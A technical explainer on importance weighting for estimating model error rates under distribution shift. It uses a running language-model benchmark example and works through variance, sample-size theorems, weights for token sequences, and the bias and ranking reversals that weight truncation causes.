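# Truncating and normalising importance weights when estimating model performance

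## Estimating performance in one population from data drawn from another

Importance weighting is a method for estimating how well a model performs in one population from labelled examples drawn from another. Evaluators use it because labels are expensive and often exist only for a different place or time. A company may have graded answers to last year's benchmark and want the error rate on this month's traffic. A hospital may be considering a diagnostic model whose makers measured its accuracy on other hospitals' patients. The method gives each labelled example a weight, which is large if the example is more typical of the new population than of the old one, and then averages the weighted scores. When the two populations differ greatly, a few examples can receive very large weights and make the average unstable. Practitioners then truncate the weights (cap them at a maximum) or normalise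 them (divide them by their sum), but either change can introduce an error of its own.

The source distribution is the one the labelled examples come from. The target distribution is the one on which the evaluator wants to know the model's performance. The loss is the score averaged over examples; if it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. An example's importance weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source.

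### The weighting identity

Suppose a developer has tested a language model, model A, on a benchmark of mostly everyday chat prompts, with some prompts about programming and very few about law. A customer wants to use the model in an office where nearly a third of the prompts will be about law.

| Kind of prompt | Source share | Target share | Weight | Model A's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
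| Chat | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.556 | 0.02 |
| Programming | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 0.10 |
| Legal | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.40 |

On the benchmark, model A's error rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.40, or 3.1%. In the customer's office it will be 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 15%. The model's error rate on each kind of prompt is the same in both places, so the difference comes entirely from the mixture of prompts.

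The weights recover the second figure from the first set of data. Write s(x) for the probability of an input x under the source, t(x) for its probability under the target, and L(x) for the model's average loss on that input. The weight is w(x) = t(x) / s(x). If the evaluator samples from the source and multiplies each loss by its weight, the expected result is

Σ s(x) · w(x) · L(x) = Σ s(x) · [t(x) / s(x)] · L(x)

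= Σ t(x) · L(x),

which is the average loss under the target. The source probability cancels. For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum and nothing else changes. With L(x) set to 1 throughout, the same two lines show that the weights themselves average to one under the source.

A benchmark sample of 1,000 prompts with exactly the expected composition has 900 chat prompts with 18 errors, 90 programming prompts with 9 errors and 10 legal prompts with 4 errors. The weighted errors are 18 × 0.556 = 10 for chat, 9 × 2.22 = 20 for programming and 4 × 30 = 120 for legal. Dividing their total, 150, by 1,000 gives an estimated error rate of 15%.

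### What the identity requires

The second line of the derivation uses the same L(x) for both populations, which in the example means that the office's legal prompts are no harder for model A than the benchmark's. If model A failed on 60% of the office's legal prompts, the true target error would be 21%, but the weighted average would still be 15%. Statisticians call a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes intact covariate shift. Under this assumption, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proved in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* that weighting removes the bias for any model and any loss function, including a plain count of errors.

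An evaluator cannot check the assumption directly, as Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, because the evaluator lacks the target labels that would refute it. The assumption is also easy to violate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with deployments in which the quality of the recorded data changes along with the population. If a form starts recording a field wrongly, the same recorded input no longer describes the same case, and no reweighting of old examples will reveal the effect on the error rate.

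The weights must also be correct. If an evaluator wrongly believed that the office's prompts would be 60% chat, 25% programming and 15% legal, they would compute a target error of 9.7%, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. Sugiyama and colleagues assume in their proof that the ratio of probabilities is known, but in practice the evaluator usually has to estimate it, most often from unlabelled examples of the target.

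A less obvious mistake in computing the weights is to misidentify the source. Ulichney and Coston study clinical models where outcomes are recorded only for patients a doctor chose to test, so the labelled patients are not a representative sample even of the original hospital. Their formula therefore multiplies the usual weight by the inverse of the probability that a patient with those features has a recorded outcome. This works only if the decision to test depended on features in the record.

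Finally, the source has to cover the target, meaning that s(x) must be above zero wherever t(x) is. If the benchmark had contained no legal prompts, the weighted average would have had an expectation of 3%, the contribution of chat and programming alone, however many prompts the developer labelled. (Strictly, a gap is harmless where the loss is zero, but an evaluator can rarely know that in advance.) The target doesn't have to cover the source, because prompts that occur in the benchmark but never in the office get a weight of zero, which wastes labels without distorting the result. Ulichney and Coston make the stronger requirement that the weight never exceed some fixed number, which is 30 in the running example.

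Whether the source covers the target depends on how finely the evaluator describes the inputs. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two features. The first has overlapping distributions in source and target. The second always lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target, and doesn't affect the loss. Weighting on both features gives every source example a weight of zero, so the estimated loss is always zero, whereas weighting on the first feature alone gives the right answer. In the running example, the evaluator likewise weights by kind of prompt and ignores the exact wording. This requires a stronger version of the first condition, namely that the average loss within each kind is the same in both populations, even if the wording differs.

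### Origins in surveys and simulation

Survey statisticians met the problem first. A survey may deliberately sample large firms more often than small ones, in which case a plain average of the answers describes the sample rather than the country. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave each unit a weight inversely proportional to its chance of entering the sample. Hansen and Hurwitz had published the analogous result in 1943 for samples in which the same unit can appear twice. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023), a history of the field, explains that this mattered because it showed that unequal sampling need not bias an estimate, as long as the chances of inclusion are known and none is zero. Known chances make the weights correct, and nonzero chances ensure coverage. A survey designer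 can guarantee both on paper by setting the chances, but an evaluator who inherits a benchmark cannot.

At about the same time, researchers in Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by averaging over random draws, arrived at the idea for a different reason. They wanted to sample unrepresentatively on purpose, because computing was slow and some draws were more informative than others. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, presented importance sampling as one of three general ways to get the same accuracy from fewer draws.

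Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) combined the two lines of work for fitting statistical models, rather than evaluating them. If the model's form is wrong, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of target to source probability. If the form is right, equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere in between. Evaluation needs weighting even when the form is right, because a correctly specified model still has a different average loss in a population with more hard cases.

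Sugiyama and colleagues applied the weights to cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of its training data. In a toy regression problem, they fitted straight lines to 150 points whose inputs centred on 1, while the test inputs centred on 2, and used ordinary and weighted cross-validation to choose a tuning parameter. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version, close to the 0.069 achieved by using the test error itself to choose the parameter. They constructed the shift themselves, with known probabilities, so the result shows how well the method can work when its conditions hold.

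### Three uses in model evaluation

In the most familiar use of importance weights, which includes the running example, a fixed model is evaluated on a new distribution of inputs. The weights depend only on the old and new input distributions, not on the model's behaviour. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, apply this to language model benchmarks, reweighting the items by a profile such as difficulty or subject so that the score reflects a deployment mixture. They develop the theory for these deployment-weighted scores, but their experiments, on eight benchmarks, test a related estimate of accuracy within each profile.

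A second use keeps the prompts and changes the model. Suppose a company has logs of an old model's responses, with users' ratings, and wants to know what ratings a new model would have received. Reinforcement learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is any rule for choosing an action in a situation, or here a response to a prompt. In the identity, x is now a prompt together with its response. The prompts come from the same distribution for both models, so their probabilities cancel, and the weight is the new model's probability of giving that response divided by the old model's. A response that the new model would give 2% of the time and the old one gave 0.5% of the time gets a weight of 4. The earlier conditions now require that a given response to a given prompt get the same rating whichever model wrote it, and that the old model had some chance of writing every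 response the new one might write.

Using logs avoids the cost and risk of a live experiment, according to *OTROPE* (2026). However, the logs come from earlier models, which may lag well behind the one under evaluation, and the probability ratio for a long response is highly unstable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) observes that off-policy evaluation normally assumes nobody can run the new policy, but an evaluator can often generate fresh responses from the new language model and have a calibrated automatic judge score them. Reweighting logs alone is for cases where running the model again is impossible.

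In the remaining use, the evaluator chooses the source. Suppose a model produces a harmful output once in 100,000 responses. A test of 10,000 responses will contain no harmful output about 90% of the time, and the estimated risk will be zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) are both motivated by this failure of plain sampling. The remedy is to sample from a proposal, a distribution the evaluator picks because the rare event is common in it. If harmful outputs make up a tenth of the proposal's responses, and the proposal raises the probability of each by the same factor, then 10,000 responses contain about 1,000 harmful ones. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.0001, so the weighted average is about one in 100,000, which is the true rate.

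*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a second language model as the proposal and a classifier to judge harm. The estimate is unbiased provided that the two models can produce the same outputs, so its accuracy depends on how much it varies from sample to sample. Ionides (2008) points out in *Truncated Importance Sampling* that a proposal exactly proportional to the loss times the target probability would remove this variation, because every draw would give the same answer. However, computing the weights for that proposal requires the quantity being estimated. With real proposals, a harmful output that the proposal seldom produces can still have a very large weight. An evaluator who sees this happen can change the proposal and sample again, which isn't possible when the data come from last year's benchmark or an old model's logs.

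### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimate's bias is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own average, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It splits exactly in two:

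mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The unweighted benchmark score in the running example is an extreme case of bias with little variance. With 1,000 independently drawn prompts, its standard deviation is about 0.55 percentage points, so repeated tests would give scores close to 3.1%, which is 11.9 points too low. The mean squared error is 141.9 squared percentage points, and variance accounts for only 0.3 of that. Using a million labelled prompts would remove nearly all of the variance but would not reduce the bias.

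With correct weights, the estimate is unbiased and all of its error comes from variance. Truncation replaces every weight above a ceiling with the ceiling, which lowers the variance but usually introduces some bias. Ionides judges this trade-off by mean squared error. The possible gain depends on how variable the weighted average was before truncation. An evaluator who could label 1,000 prompts from the customer's office would have an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The weighted average of 1,000 benchmark prompts has the same expectation, but *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) shows that its variance is higher when large weights are common, because each squared loss contributes to the variance in proportion to its weight.

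## Why a few large weights can dominate the estimate

In the running example, a sample of 1,000 benchmark prompts contains about four legal errors. Each has a weight of 30, so it adds 3 percentage points to the estimated error rate. All the other errors together add about 3 points more. If the sample contains two legal errors, the estimate is 9%, and if it contains six, 21%. Estimates commonly vary this much between samples, even though every weight is correct.

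### The variance of the weighted average

Suppose that the examples are independent draws from the source. Write ℓ for the loss on one example, w for its weight and μ for the true average loss under the target. The estimate is the average of n products wℓ, each with expectation μ, so its variance is the variance of one product divided by n:

variance = (1/n) × (E_s[w²ℓ²] − μ²),

where E_s means an average over the source and E_t an average over the target. By the weighting identity, one factor of w turns the source average into a target average, and the other is left over:

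E_s[w²ℓ²] = E_t[wℓ²].

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, compare this variance with that of an estimate from n examples labelled in the target, which is (1/n) × (E_t[ℓ²] − μ²). The only difference is the extra w in the formula for the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate is therefore less precise than direct labelling if the losses fall mostly on examples with weights above one, and more precise if they fall on examples with weights below one. This is why a well-chosen proposal can give a more precise estimate than plain sampling. If model A had made all its errors on chat prompts, where the weight is 0.556, the benchmark would have given a more precise estimate than the same number of labelled prompts from the office.

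Model A's errors are mostly in the other place. A loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average squared loss on each kind of prompt is just the error rate, and

E_s[w²ℓ²] = 0.90 × 0.556² × 0.02 + 0.09 × 2.22² × 0.10 + 0.01 × 30² × 0.40

= 0.006 + 0.044 + 3.600 = 3.65.

Legal prompts make up 1% of the benchmark but account for 3.60 of the second moment of 3.65. Subtracting μ² (0.0225) and dividing by 1,000 gives a variance of 0.0036, or a standard error of 6.0 percentage points. To match the standard error of 1.1 points from 1,000 labelled office prompts, the developer would need about 28,500 benchmark prompts. Weighting is still worthwhile here because its mean squared error is 36 squared percentage points, compared with 142 for the unweighted score.

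An evaluator who doesn't yet know where the errors fall can bound E_s[w²ℓ²] using the weights alone. If no loss exceeds 1, E_s[w²ℓ²] is at most the mean squared weight, E_s[w²], which is 9.72 in the running example. The mean squared weight minus 1 is the variance of the weights, also called the chi-squared divergence between target and source. The mean squared weight also equals E_t[w], so it cannot exceed the largest weight. If the weights have a fixed maximum, as Ulichney and Coston require, the variance is therefore finite.

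### A shift between two normal distributions

Continuous inputs often have no maximum weight. Suppose that some measure of difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 on the benchmark, and one with mean m and variance 1 in deployment. The ratio of the two densities is

w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2).

The squared weight is exp(2mx − m²). The average of exp(2mx) over the source is exp(2m²), so the mean squared weight is exp(m²). That is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation, 55 for two and 8,100 for three.

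The largest contributions to the mean squared weight come from inputs around 2m, well beyond the centre of the target. At m = 2, half of it comes from inputs above 4, which the source produces about three times in 100,000 draws. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the weights will look far less variable than they are. Even 100 million draws can be too few when m is larger. Sanz-Alonso (2016) used that many in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* to estimate a sample-size bound based on the chi-squared divergence. At m = 3.5 his estimate was about 10,000, whereas the exact formula gives about 170,000.

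### Infinite variance

The variance can also be infinite when the two distributions look unremarkable. Let the target be an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the source an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. If θ is above one, the source has the shorter tail and the weight is exp((θ − 1)x)/θ, which grows without limit. The mean squared weight is

∫ t(x)²/s(x) dx = (1/θ) ∫ exp(−(2 − θ)x) dx = 1 / (θ(2 − θ))

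as long as θ is below 2. It is 1.3 at θ = 1.5 and 50 at θ = 1.99. From θ = 2 upward the integral diverges.

In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) simulated the case θ = 3 a hundred times and tracked the average weight, whose true value is one, as the number of draws grew. (They give the source's rate as 1/3, but their results fit a source whose mean is 1/3.) The running averages were still making large jumps at 100,000 draws. The formula for the weight implies that about one in fifty runs of 100,000 draws contains a weight above 10,000, which alone raises the average by more than 0.1.

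An estimate with infinite variance still converges to the truth, but slowly. At θ = 3, a thousandfold increase in sample size reduces the typical error about tenfold, compared with 32-fold when the variance is finite. The speed depends on how quickly very large weights become rare. The tail shape k, covered in a later section, measures this.

Normal distributions can have the same problem. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a formula for the mean squared weight between any two normal distributions. In one dimension, it is infinite when the target's variance is at least twice the source's, so a standard deviation 42% larger is enough. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns against light-tailed sources for this reason. Using a normal source for a heavier-tailed target is a problem, though the reverse is safe.

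### How large a sample is needed

The variance formula implies a sufficient sample size, but Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that it is often much larger than the estimate needs. Their own answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight over the target:

D = Σ t(x) · log w(x).

D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the target often produces examples that the source rarely does. The theorem is that a sample of about exp(D) examples is necessary and sufficient if the log weights of most target examples are close to D.

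In its exact form, the theorem has two halves. Take a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of n = exp(D + a), with a positive. The average absolute error is then at most

exp(−a/4) + 2 × √P_t(log w > D + a/2),

where P_t is a probability under the target. For a smaller sample, n = exp(D − a), Chatterjee and Diaconis consider a loss that is always 1, so that the right answer is 1. The probability that the estimate reaches even 1 − δ is at most

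exp(−a/2) + P_t(log w ≤ D − a/2) / (1 − δ).

Weights average one over the source, so at most a fraction 1/c of source draws can have a weight above c. A sample much smaller than c will therefore probably contain no such draw. If the target's log weights cluster around D and c is somewhat below exp(D), most of the target consists of examples with weights above c, and the sample will probably miss them. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a matching result for the normalised estimate, so dividing by the sum of the weights does not avoid the sample size requirement.

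The change from failure to success is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. If the log weights typically vary by 4 around D, the theorem determines the required sample size only to within a factor of about exp(4), or 55, in either direction. By Owen's calculation, a guarantee with 95% confidence would take more than 6.55 × 10¹² times exp(D) draws. In the running example, D is 0.89 and exp(D) is 2.4, but two or three prompts are too few to estimate an error rate. The theorem is informative when D is large compared with the spread of the log weights. For a small problem with known weights, the variance formula is more useful.

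Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference with coin flips. The source is the number of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence D is 8.2, so the theorem gives a sample size of about 3,700, to within a factor of about 50 in either direction. The mean squared weight is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or 2.8 million.

A reliable estimate here requires more than 3,700 sets of flips, but far fewer than the variance implies. A fair coin gives 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 sets, so most samples of 3,700 sets contain no such results, even though they make up just over half of the target. More than half of the mean squared weight comes from results with 84 or more heads, which a fair coin produces about once in a trillion sets. These results make up only 0.1% of the target, so a sample without them loses at most 0.1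 percentage points from an estimated error rate. They dominate the variance because the estimate is far too high in the extremely rare sample that includes one.

Sanz-Alonso concludes that requiring a moderate mean squared error is too strict, because the mean squared error can be infinite even when the error is almost certain to be small. In the exponential example with θ = 3, the mean squared weight is infinite, but exp(D) is only 2.5.

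The variance is still relevant. Sanz-Alonso and Wang proved that some bounded losses need a sample of the order of the mean squared weight, assuming that the weights' standard deviation across the target is below their mean. Large weights then belong to a substantial part of the target, so missing them matters. The running example is similar in this respect, because the weight of 30 belongs to 30% of the office's prompts.

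### Rare events

When an event is rare, even an estimate of zero has a small absolute error, so Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of the theorem for the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. The required sample size is again the exponential of a divergence, but the target distribution is now restricted to cases where the event occurs.

In the earlier example, where one response in 100,000 is harmful, it takes 100,000 draws from the model itself to get one harmful response on average. With the proposal from that example, it takes 10. That is 10,000 times fewer draws, though neither sample size gives a very precise estimate.

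The gain can be much greater. A fair coin lands heads at least 90 times in 100 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so plain simulation is infeasible. If the evaluator samples from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the required sample falls to about five. The original divergence between target and source would have been misleading, because the fair and biased coins are very far apart but the proposal only has to resemble the target within the rare event.

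### Weights for sequences multiply

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. So when an evaluator reweights an old model's logs to assess a new model, the weight of a response is a product of ratios, one for each token, of the new model's probability to the old model's.

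If the token ratios are independent, the mean squared weight of a sequence is the product of the mean squared weights of its tokens, as Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*. Suppose that at every step the old model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and the new model chooses the first 55% of the time. The mean squared weight for one token is (0.55² + 0.45²)/0.5, which is 1.01. For 500 tokens it is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and for 1,000 tokens it is about 21,000.

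In a response of 1,000 tokens, the old model produces the favoured token about 500 times and the new model about 550 times, with a standard deviation of 16 in both cases. About half of the new model's responses contain 550 or more favoured tokens, but fewer than one in 1,000 of the old model's do. In a log of 1,000 responses from the old model, about one example therefore has to represent half of the new model's responses.

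| Source and target | Mean squared weight | exp(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Normal, shift of 2 | 55 | 7.4 |
| Exponential, θ = 3 | infinite | 2.5 |
| 100 coin flips, 50% against 70% heads | 2.8 million | 3,700 |
| 500 tokens, 50% against 55% | 145 | 12 |
| 1,000 tokens, 50% against 55% | 21,000 | 150 |

Real token ratios are not independent, because earlier tokens affect later ones, so the growth may be faster or slower than in this calculation. But Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that extending a response always increases the variance of its weight if the two models can still differ on the added text. The later ratios average one, so they add noise without correcting anything in the earlier part. An evaluator can therefore leave them out if its score depends only on the earlier part, such as the first 100 tokens, but needs them if it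 rates the whole response.

Researchers who train language models on responses from slightly older versions face the same problem. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that the weights can span several orders of magnitude for long records of a model's work on a task. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using responses up to ten updates old. Although they capped the weights at 8, a few responses came to dominate the updates, and accuracy on held-out problems then fell sharply. They used the weights to estimate the direction in which to change the model, not its performance, but the weights were the same products of token ratios.

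A few large weights can also dominate estimates outside language models when each weight is a product of many factors. Owen estimated the chance that a ten-task software project with random task times, which takes about 18 days on average, would take more than 70. He first sampled from a proposal that quadrupled the average length of every task, and one of the 10,000 draws had 43% of the total weight. By the exponential formula with θ = 1/4, the mean squared weight is 2.29 for one task and 2.29¹⁰, or about 3,900, for ten. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that determined the planned finishing date, which reduces the mean squared weight to 27. With 200,000 draws, he estimated the chance at 3.2 in 100,000, with about 1,200 times less variance than plain sampling.

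A few large weights can dominate the estimate even when the source has heavier tails than the target. Vehtari and colleagues shifted the source slightly in each of up to 64 dimensions and found that the weights became more variable as dimensions were added, even when the source's tails were heavier.

### Typical samples and rare ones

The plain weighted estimate is unbiased, so its errors average out over many samples. But an evaluator usually has only one sample, and a single estimate can be more likely to fall on one side of the true value than the other.

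Suppose the developer had labelled only 100 benchmark prompts. Each legal error would then add 30 points to the estimate. About 67% of such samples contain no legal error and give an estimate of around 3%. Another 27% contain one and give about 33%, and the remaining 6% give 63% or more. These estimates average 15%, the true error rate, but hardly any are close to it. With 1,000 prompts, the samples are split much more evenly, with 43% containing fewer than the expected four legal errors and 37% containing more.

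Kouw and Loog found the same pattern with continuous inputs. Their target distribution was normal with standard deviation 1, and their source distribution was normal with standard deviation 0.75. They drew 10,000 data sets at each of several sizes and estimated the average squared loss of a fixed linear classifier. Most data sets gave a slight underestimate and a few gave a large overestimate. (The paper's abstract reverses these directions, but its analysis and conclusion match the ones given here.) With two examples per data set, underestimates were twice as common as overestimates.

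The skew also affected the choice between models when Kouw and Loog used the estimates to select a tuning parameter. With two examples, the selected values were on average about 1 too high when the loss was underestimated and about 2 too low when it was overestimated. With 32 examples, the difference had almost disappeared.

That figure of 32 is specific to a mild shift, with a mean squared weight of only 1.6. In the 1,000-token example, half of the logged responses have a weight below 0.007, and a small number of very large weights bring the average up to one. Kouw and Loog add that the skew reverses when the source is wider than the target. When the skew takes its usual form, the estimate is usually too low. This makes a new model look safer than it is if the evaluator is estimating how often it gives harmful responses, but worse than it is if the evaluator is estimating its average user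 rating from the same logs.

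## Truncating weights at a ceiling

Truncation replaces every weight above a ceiling with the ceiling, which limits how much any one example can add to the estimate. In the running example, with 1,000 benchmark prompts and a ceiling of 10, two unexpected legal errors raise the estimated error rate by 2 percentage points instead of 6. But the legal prompts then count for only a third of what they should, which makes the estimate too low on average.

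### The truncated estimate

Write τ for the ceiling. The estimate that Ionides analysed is

(1/n) × Σ min(wᵢ, τ) · ℓᵢ.

Truncation changes only the examples with weights above τ, so all of the bias comes from them:

bias = Σ (τ · s(x) − t(x)) · L(x), summed over inputs with w(x) > τ.

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. The plain weighted average counts each input whose weight exceeds τ at its target probability t(x), and the truncated average counts it at τ · s(x), which is smaller. In the running example, only legal prompts have weights above 10, so the bias is (10 × 0.01 − 0.30) × 0.40, or −8 percentage points. The expected estimate is therefore 7%, although the true error rate is 15%.

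The bound on the variance follows from a simple inequality. The truncated weight is never more than τ and never more than w, so its square is at most τ · w. Averaging over the source and applying the weighting identity gives

variance ≤ (1/n) × τ · E_t[ℓ²].

This bound is finite even when the plain weighted average has infinite variance. With 1,000 benchmark prompts and a ceiling of 10, the bound is 0.0015. Truncation reduces the actual variance from 0.0036 to 0.00045, and the standard error from 6.0 points to 2.1.

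Ionides used the two formulas to show when the estimate converges to the truth. The ceiling has to grow without limit as the sample grows, so that the bias disappears, but more slowly than the sample size, so that the variance also disappears. A fixed ceiling below the largest weight usually leaves a bias that more data cannot remove.

### The direction of the bias

If the score is never negative, every term in the bias formula is zero or negative, so truncation can only lower the expected estimate. In *Double Clipping*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) write the same bias as an average over the target, in which each example above the ceiling keeps only a fraction τ/w of its weight. That fraction is one third for the office's legal prompts, which make up 30% of the target, so truncation removes two thirds of that 30%, or 20% of the target. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal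 Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) note that the share removed equals one minus the mean truncated weight, so an evaluator can estimate it without labels.

Whether the model looks better or worse than it is depends on what the score counts. If it counts errors, model A's expected estimate is 7% instead of 15%, which is flattering. If it counts correct answers, the expected estimate is

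0.50 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 73%,

although the true accuracy is 85%. The same data and the same ceiling therefore make both the error rate and the accuracy look too low. The two estimates add up to 80%, because truncation in effect gives the missing 20% of the target a score of zero. (Dividing by the sum of the truncated weights, a method covered in the next section, makes them add up to 100% again.)

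In a safety test that counts harmful responses, a harmless response scores zero, so truncation understates the risk. If users rate responses from −1 to 1, zero is a neutral rating, and the bias can go in either direction.

### The break-even sample size

With a fixed ceiling, the variance shrinks as the sample grows but the bias stays the same. Truncation therefore tends to help in small samples and do harm in large ones. In the running example, a ceiling of 10 adds a squared bias of 0.0064 and reduces the variance from 3.628/n to 0.445/n. The gain equals the loss when

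0.0064 = (3.628 − 0.445)/n,

which gives n = 497. Below about 500 prompts, truncating at 10 lowers the mean squared error, and above that it raises it. The table gives the mean squared error in squared percentage points. Its last two columns use ceilings that depend on the sample size.

| Benchmark prompts | No truncation | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of √n | Best possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
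| 100 | 363 | 109 | 109 (ceiling 10) | 107 (ceiling 8.6) |
| 500 | 73 | 73 | 50 (ceiling 22.4) | 49 (ceiling 20) |
| 1,000 | 36 | 68 | 36 (no effect) | 29 (ceiling 24) |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 64 | 3.6 (no effect) | 3.5 (ceiling 29.3) |

The best possible ceiling depends on model A's true error rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. Even with that ceiling, an estimate from 100 prompts is typically off by about 10 percentage points when the true rate is 15%. Truncation improves a very bad estimate, but it doesn't replace the missing legal prompts.

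### Reversed rankings

Truncation can change the order in which models rank, because it lowers the estimated error rate most for a model that fails on the examples with the largest weights. Ionides suggests that bias matters less when the aim is to find the best of several options, but this reasoning applies when the bias is about the same for all of them and so leaves their order intact.

Suppose the customer is also considering model B, which has error rates of 6% on chat, 12% on programming and 20% on legal prompts.

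| | Benchmark | Office | Expected estimate with a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.1% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Model B | 6.7% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

Model B is the better choice for the office, but truncation lowers model A's estimated error rate by 8 points and model B's by only 4, so model A appears better. Any ceiling below 12 has this effect. Model A still appears better if we score correct answers instead of errors, with an estimated accuracy of 73.0% against 72.6% for model B.

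With a ceiling on the weights, collecting more data can make the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose the developer tests both models on the same 100,000 benchmark prompts, and the models' errors are independent within each kind of prompt. The plain weighted average will almost always favour model B, but the estimate with a ceiling of 10 will favour model A about 96% of the time.

Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, found a similar problem at the advertising company Criteo. They wanted to predict from an old recommender's logs how many clicks a new one would get. They point out that truncation causes little bias only if the new system performs badly on the recommendations it makes much more often than the old one. Developers normally propose a new system because they hope it will perform well on those recommendations. The old system's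 score is a plain average of the logged clicks, with every weight equal to one, so truncation lowers only the new system's score.

They compared the predictions with 39 live experiments, using a ceiling of 100. The correlation between predicted and measured improvement was −0.15 ± 0.35, and the predictions missed 64% of the real improvements. In one experiment that they examined in detail, detecting a 1% improvement required a ceiling below 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias. That guarantee assumes the worst case, so the actual bias may have been smaller.

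Gilotte and colleagues also tried trimming, which drops the examples whose weights exceed the ceiling, and got very similar results because those weights were so far above it. Trimming and truncating differ more when the weights are only moderately above the ceiling. In the running example, dropping the legal prompts gives an expected error rate of 3% instead of 7%.

### Ceilings that grow with the sample

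To find how fast the ceiling should grow, Ionides assumed that the loss is bounded and that the weights have a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of a weight above z is proportional to z^(−1/k) when z is large. The variance of the weights is infinite when k, the tail shape, is above one half.

1. The bias is proportional to the average amount by which weights exceed the ceiling. Integrating z^(−1/k) from τ upward gives a bias of order τ^(1−1/k).
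2. If k is above one half, large weights dominate the variance even after truncation. The mean squared truncated weight is of order τ^(2−1/k), so the variance is of order τ^(2−1/k)/n.
3. The mean squared error falls fastest when the squared bias and the variance shrink at the same rate. Setting τ^(2−2/k) equal to τ^(2−1/k)/n gives τ = n^k.

With this ceiling, the mean squared error is of order n^(−2(1−k)). The largest weight in a sample of n is typically also of order n^k, so the best ceiling affects only a few examples. The best ceiling is higher when the tails are heavier, which Ionides calls slightly strange. This happens because more of the target then lies above any given ceiling, so the bias is harder to reduce.

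If k is below one half, the variance is of order 1/n with or without truncation, so a ceiling can only bring a smaller improvement. A ceiling that grows too slowly can also add too much bias. With a ceiling of n^(1/4) and k between one third and one half, for example, the squared bias shrinks more slowly than 1/n and eventually exceeds the variance.

Because k is usually unknown, Ionides recommends a ceiling of √n. This ceiling keeps the squared bias below order 1/n whenever the variance is finite, and the estimate still converges to the true value when the variance is infinite. The recommendation is for weights that average one. If the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor, the ceiling should be √n times their mean.

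Ionides tested the rule on a normal target with standard deviation 1 and a normal source with standard deviation 0.75, using a constant loss of 1. The weights have a tail shape of about 0.44, so their variance is finite. A ceiling of n^(1/4) performed badly in large samples because of bias, and n^(3/4) removed too little variance. A ceiling of √n gave a mean squared error only slightly above the lowest any ceiling could achieve.

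When the variance is infinite, √n is lower than the ideal ceiling. In the exponential example with θ = 3, where k is two thirds, the ideal ceiling grows as n^(2/3). A thousandfold increase in the sample then reduces the typical error tenfold, but with a ceiling of √n it reduces it only about 5.6-fold. For the average weight, whose true value is one, a million draws give these results:

| Ceiling | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
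|---|---|---|---|
| √n = 1,000 | −1.2% | 0.48% | 1.3% |
| n^(2/3) = 10,000 | −0.4% | 0.87% | 0.95% |

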